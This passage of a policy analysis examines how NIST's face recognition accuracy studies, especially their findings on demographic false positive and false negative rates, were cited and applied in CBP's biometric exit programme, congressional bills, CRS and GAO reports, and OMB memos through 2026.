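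The top algorithm, from VisionLabs, had no false negatives on 428 of the 567 flights when the gallery held one photo per person, and on 545 when it held an average of six. NEC-3 correctly identified 98.7% of travellers with one photo and 99.0% with several. That is close to CBP's own match rate, but the VisionLabs algorithm made only about a tenth as many errors as NEC-3. So NEC's high ranking, which Wagner had cited, was out of date by 2021, at least for the version NIST tested.

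False negatives differed little between regions. Many algorithms missed women slightly more often than men, but NEC-3 did not. The differences in false positives were again much larger:

- Every algorithm had more false positives for women, typically two or three times as many as for men, although the gap was notably smaller for a few developers, including NEC.
- Rates were commonly about ten times higher for Asian women than for European men.
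- With one algorithm from Canon, rates varied by a factor of 30 across the groups.
- With NEC-3, most estimates were between 2 and 7 per 10,000 searches, a factor of 3.5.

The NEC result is the best public evidence in these studies on whether NISTIR 8280's findings applied to CBP. NISTIR 8381 used real border photos of travellers from 11 regions, including East and South Asia, instead of mugshots. The result supports Wagner's claim that NEC's software treated groups much more evenly than most, but not Rogers's stronger claim that there was no difference. Some of the remaining spread may be chance, because each estimate comes from a single simulated flight.

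Another Canon algorithm wrongly matched Asian women in about 1 of 333 searches, from which Grother and colleagues estimate one or two false positives per boarding. They say this may be acceptable, but that it disadvantages Asian women trying to record their departure. The estimate is probably too high for ordinary boarding, because it uses an error rate measured on people who weren't in the gallery, and most passengers are.

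In its press release announcing the study, NIST said that demographic differences "have little effect". It supported this by saying that false negatives were rare for everyone, but did not mention the tenfold gap in false positives. A member of Congress who read only the release would have come away with roughly the view Rogers expressed in 2020. The omission is surprising because NIST had carefully separated the two kinds of error in its 2019 report.

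### Was this the test that CBP promised?

The findings mostly did not apply. Grother and colleagues write that NIST had planned to test CBP's operational algorithm on actual images from the system, but that several problems, including the pandemic, had "derailed" this. They instead tested developers' prototypes, as in 2019. They had no passport or visa photos, and no record of which camera, airport or flight each departure photo came from. They state that their results do not show how well any particular TVS works.

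These differences have mixed effects. Real galleries include better photos, which should make TVS more accurate than the simulation, and real flights carry a more mixed group of passengers, which should reduce false positives. But airline staff often steer families and very tall or short passengers away from the cameras, so the photos NIST received may have been easier to match than average.

NISTIR 8381 delivered part of what the agreement called for. It shows how changing the threshold reduces false positives or false negatives at the expense of the other, that having several photos of each person helps, and that CBP would gain from updating its algorithm often. It also tested galleries of 42,000 people, roughly the number an airport security checkpoint might need. With these larger galleries, NEC-3's false negative rate rose from 1.29% to 1.78%, but the report does not break these results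 down by sex or region.

Gambler told a House subcommittee in July 2022 that NIST had agreed to assess differences in the accuracy of TVS between groups, and that it "completed this report in July 2021". Her source was NISTIR 8381. She did not say that the planned test of the operational algorithm had not taken place, so members could easily have believed that NIST had tested CBP's system.

### The 2025 rule

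Before 2025, CBP could require biometrics from departing foreign nationals only under pilot programmes, which could cover no more than 15 airports and seaports. The regulations also exempted people under 14 or over 79, most Canadian visitors and some diplomats. Airlines could use TVS, CBP's face-matching service, at other airports, but only on a voluntary basis. CBP sent a draft rule to the White House budget office in November 2019, a month before NIST published NISTIR 8280.

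DHS published the final rule on 27 October 2025, and it took effect on 26 December. It allows DHS to require a photo from any foreign national who enters or leaves the country, by air, land or sea. It also removes the limit on sites and ends the age exemptions for photos.

The change in age limits matters because false positives rise most among the oldest adults and the youngest children, and NISTIR 8280's one-to-many tests left out both groups. NISTIR 8381 does not report error rates by age, although it warns that many algorithms can produce 100 times more false positives for elderly women from certain countries. The rule therefore extends CBP's face matching to the age groups for which the two studies provide the least evidence about searches.

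## What did federal bills and government-wide rules take from the report?

Since January 2020, members of Congress have introduced at least seven bills to restrict face recognition by federal agencies or police, or in subsidised housing. None has become law. Members of the House Oversight Committee promised a bipartisan bill at the January 2020 hearing, but it does not seem to have followed. Most sponsors took one general point from NISTIR 8280, that the software makes more mistakes with some groups, and used it as one argument among several.

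### Bills to halt government use

Democratic Senators Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey introduced the *Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act* (2020) six days after the February hearing. The bill would have barred federal officials from using face recognition to identify anyone in the United States without a warrant, until Congress enacted guidelines from a new 13-member commission.

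One of the bill's five findings is that face recognition has "a history of being inaccurate", particularly for women, young people, African Americans and other ethnic groups. The bill doesn't name NIST, and this list only partly matches NIST's results. The list omits the oldest adults, who had some of the largest increases in false positives. The finding also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, although black Americans had the lowest false negative rates in the mugshots.

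The Skanner News did cite the study in its coverage of the bill, reporting that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. That is well above the roughly tenfold gap NIST found for black and Asian women in mugshots.

The case for the bill hardly depended on the number. Merkley told Motherboard that face recognition "works well enough that it's a huge temptation" for a government that wants to track people. This is close to Meadows's argument that Congress should regulate use rather than accuracy. The bill would have required the commission's guidelines to prevent "biased or inaccurate results", but it does not explain how to measure bias or inaccuracy. ProPublica's bill tracker shows no Senate action after the bill was introduced. Merkley tried again in December 2022, and the Senate sent the bill to a committee.

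The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act went further. The 2020 House version, H.R. 7356, would have barred federal agencies from acquiring or using such systems unless Congress specifically authorised it, according to LegiScan's summary. Sponsors introduced the act in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but it never became law. In 2023, according to the privacy association IAPP, they pointed to "numerous studies" showing that the technology regularly misidentifies people of colour, and NIST's report was by then one of many.

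Demographic differentials are a weak basis for a complete halt to face recognition. NISTIR 8280 found some search algorithms with no detectable false positive differentials, so an agency can reply that it will buy better software. Rogers had already made roughly this reply on behalf of DHS. Surveillance is a stronger basis because better software makes that problem worse.

### What a testing condition has to specify

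Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, made the most direct use of NIST's work. His *Facial Recognition Act of 2022* would bar federal and local police from using a system unless NIST tests it every year in a benchmark designed for law enforcement. An independent body would also have to test the system in the field every year.

A rule like this has to settle at least five things, because NIST's results changed with each of them.

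| What the test must settle | What Lieu's bill provides |
|---|---|
| Task | Databases as large as those police use, which implies one-to-many searches |
| Type of error | Only "accuracy" in NIST's benchmark; false positives and false negatives in the field tests |
| Threshold | Nothing for the benchmark; the settings police typically use in the field tests |
| Photos | The kinds and quality of images that police actually search with |
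| Tolerated difference | A "sufficiently high level of accuracy", which a later rule would define |

The bill's main strength is that it would make NIST's tests more realistic. NIST would have to test the algorithms that police use, whereas in 2020 Romine could not say whether the algorithms vendors submitted matched the ones they sold. The Policing Project, which advises legislators on police technology, argues that NIST's current benchmarks are insufficient for police use because these systems combine software and people. Lieu's field tests would address much of that objection by measuring how human reviewers affect the result, which NISTIR 8280 did not study.

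The word "accuracy" is a bigger problem because the bill leaves NIST to choose which type of error to count. On NIST's mugshots, the software appeared to work well or poorly for black Americans depending on that choice.

If an investigator sets the threshold to zero, every search for someone outside the gallery returns a list of false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group and the demographic differential is zero. A useful test of these searches would have to measure something else, such as how often reviewers pick an innocent person from the list.

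The tests must also determine whether accuracy "varies significantly" by race, ethnicity, gender or age. In a very large test, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If a false match rate is 10 in 100,000 for one group and 11 in 100,000 for another, 10 million comparisons per group would produce about 1,000 and 1,100 false matches. That difference would be significant under a standard statistical test if the comparisons were independent, but few people would ban software over it. If "significantly" instead means "by a large amount", somebody has to decide how large the difference must be.

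It isn't entirely clear who would set the required level of accuracy. One subsection bans systems that have not reached a sufficient level "as determined by" NIST. Another requires the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to define that level in a rule, after consulting outside experts. The two are consistent if the Justice Department sets the standard and NIST measures systems against it. That would be sensible, since NIST measures error rates and had not itself set a limit on differentials.

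The bill's entire section on testing, including the duty to write the rule, takes effect 18 months after enactment. Read literally, the ban on insufficiently accurate systems would therefore begin on the same day as the duty to decide what "sufficiently" means. The bill also gives NIST no deadline for creating the benchmark. If the benchmark were late, police could not meet the testing requirement, which would then work as a moratorium.

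Lieu reintroduced the bill in 2023 and 2025. The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (H.R. 4695) keeps the same testing conditions and would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's part of the work. LegiScan's record shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees in July 2025. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Congress did enact a provision on testing. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, it creates a NIST programme to study and test biometric systems, including face recognition, and to bring people together to agree on common terms. The provision supports NIST's research but is much more modest than Lieu's proposal to stop police from using untested software.

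### Bills about consent and privacy

The 2023 version of the Traveler Privacy Protection Act would have banned the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) from using face recognition in any airport unless Congress expressly allowed it, according to Papers, Please! (2025), a site that campaigns for the right to travel. The milder *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* would still let TSA use the technology to verify identity at checkpoints, but TSA would generally have to notify passengers and get their express consent, according to Legilist's summary.

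This version, S. 1691, has three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, whereas no Republican sponsored Lieu's bill in 2022 or 2025. Privacy drew the support from both parties that error rates had not. Biometric Update reported that airline and travel groups urged lawmakers to oppose the bill. A Senate committee postponed its session on the bill in July 2025, and LegiScan still lists it in that committee.

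The bill hardly depends on NIST's findings, and consent does little to address the problem they describe. Checking a passenger against an identity document is one-to-one verification, the task with the largest false positive differentials. A false positive at a checkpoint lets someone travel on another person's document, and an impostor who expects a false match can consent to the scan.

Other proposals also do not rely on the report. The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act dates from 2019, before NIST published the report. In June 2025 Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced *H.R. 3782*, which would prohibit the federal government from using face recognition to verify identity, however accurate the algorithm.

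### What Congress's researchers and auditors passed on

Many members of Congress probably learned of the study from summaries. Finklea, Harris and colleagues (2020) wrote one of the more careful ones, *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs Congress. They separate false positives from false negatives, explain how the threshold trades one for the other, and say that false positive rates tended to be higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. They mention training data as a possible cause, and correctly add that NIST had not investigated this. They also suggest that Congress examine the specific algorithms that federal police use, which follows from NIST's advice to know your algorithm.

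Finklea and colleagues mistakenly give CBP's Traveler Verification Service as an example of one-to-one verification, although elsewhere they describe it as comparing a traveller with a gallery. A reader who relied on that label would apply the wrong set of NIST's results to CBP.

NIST's best-known figure, the factor of 100, has little bearing on a typical police search, as the FBI's system shows. The FBI's software searches more than 38 million criminal photos and returns a fixed number of candidates (20 by default, 50 at most) for an officer to review. The FBI forbids police to make an arrest on the result alone. Yet *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, used the figure to argue for a moratorium on police and immigration use of face recognition.

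A newer CRS report, *Facial Recognition Technology: Definitions, Applications, and Policy Considerations for Congress* (2026), describes NIST's results less precisely. It quotes GAO's statement that the technology usually "performs better on lighter-skinned men" than on darker-skinned women, and less well on children and elderly people than on younger adults. But NISTIR 8280 did not measure skin tone. GAO's statement also omits the type of error and is inconsistent with the high false positive rates for East Asians, many of whom have light skin.

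The same CRS report includes later evidence that does concern skin tone. In a 2023 study sponsored by DHS, 158 systems compared participants with earlier photos of themselves. Of these systems, 99% gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants, and 74% gave lower scores to women. A lower score in this kind of comparison can cause a false negative, but only if it falls below the threshold. In certain tests in a 2025 study, some systems that relied on older detection methods found the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. These failures happen before any comparison takes place.

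Advocacy groups told GAO, in work on housing that CRS also describes, that higher error rates for groups such as black women could lock residents out of their own buildings. A lockout is a false negative, whereas NIST found the largest demographic gaps in false positives, which would open the door to the wrong person. The groups' concern may still be justified where the entrance camera or lighting is poor, as in NIST's border photos. GAO recommended that the housing department issue written guidance on the technology that covers accuracy and renters' consent.

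CRS also describes two sets of recommendations from 2024 on issues that Lieu's bill does not settle. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised NIST to keep testing and to set enforceable standards for image quality, acceptable error rates and consistency across demographic groups, with stricter limits for riskier uses. The US Commission on Civil Rights urged Congress to authorize NIST to report error rates by demographic group and to write a protocol for testing deployed systems.

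### The White House memos

For about a year, the executive branch had rules that were closer to NIST's approach than anything Congress passed. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). According to the law firm Crowell, agencies using AI that affects people's rights had to check whether it produced significant disparities between demographic groups in real use. They had to mitigate disparities that perpetuate discrimination, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not.

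*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this rule to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia, so NISTIR 8280 should not get sole credit for it. That advocacy led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which directly influenced the memo.

OMB's memo on buying AI, *M-24-18* (2024), deals with face recognition specifically. It told agencies to write contracts that:

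- require vendors to submit their systems to NIST's evaluations "where practicable"
- verify, from tests in operational conditions, that a system is sufficiently accurate across different groups
- require an adjustable minimum similarity threshold and minimum quality standards for photos
- require logs of the images searched, the system's settings, and the candidates and scores it returned

The memo also called for laboratory tests first, then continuous tests of the version in use. The continuous tests address the main limitation of NISTIR 8280, which tested prototypes rather than working systems. The logs would have helped with Armstrong's worry that police lose track of false matches. But OMB, like Lieu, did not say which error rate should be similar across groups, or how similar. An adjustable threshold helps only if someone sets it to a good value.

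In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memos. The new memo on using AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, and OMB does not seem to have replaced it. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and to assess its potential effects on civil rights. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

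The new testing requirement calls for tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" but does not mention demographic groups. An agency without access to the model may send test data to the vendor, which can then test its own product and return the results. NIST instead runs developers' algorithms itself, on photos it holds.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the required practices, or stop using the AI. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency may still compare error rates between groups as part of its civil rights assessment, but it is no longer explicitly instructed to, as it was in 2024.

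### Face searches by phone

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has reportedly begun to use face recognition away from the border. CRS describes Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to photograph a person's face and send the image to CBP's Traveler Verification Service for a one-to-many search. CRS warns that misidentification may contribute to someone's detention. It also mentions a Minnesota lawsuit in which a US citizen claims that ICE detained him after agents repeatedly tried to scan his face.

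The evidence on CBP's airport matching doesn't apply well to this use. An officer who stops a stranger has no passenger list, so the gallery is presumably much larger than one for a flight, and the person may not be in it. The largest galleries in NIST's simulation held only 42,000 people. A false positive is also more harmful here, because the software could match someone the officer is about to detain to another person's immigration record.

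Lieu's bill would bar officers from using face recognition to enforce the immigration laws, however accurate the software is. That clause was already in the 2022 version, so it was not a response to Mobile Fortify. Read literally, the clause might also cover biometric exit, since one purpose of that programme is to find people who overstay their visas.
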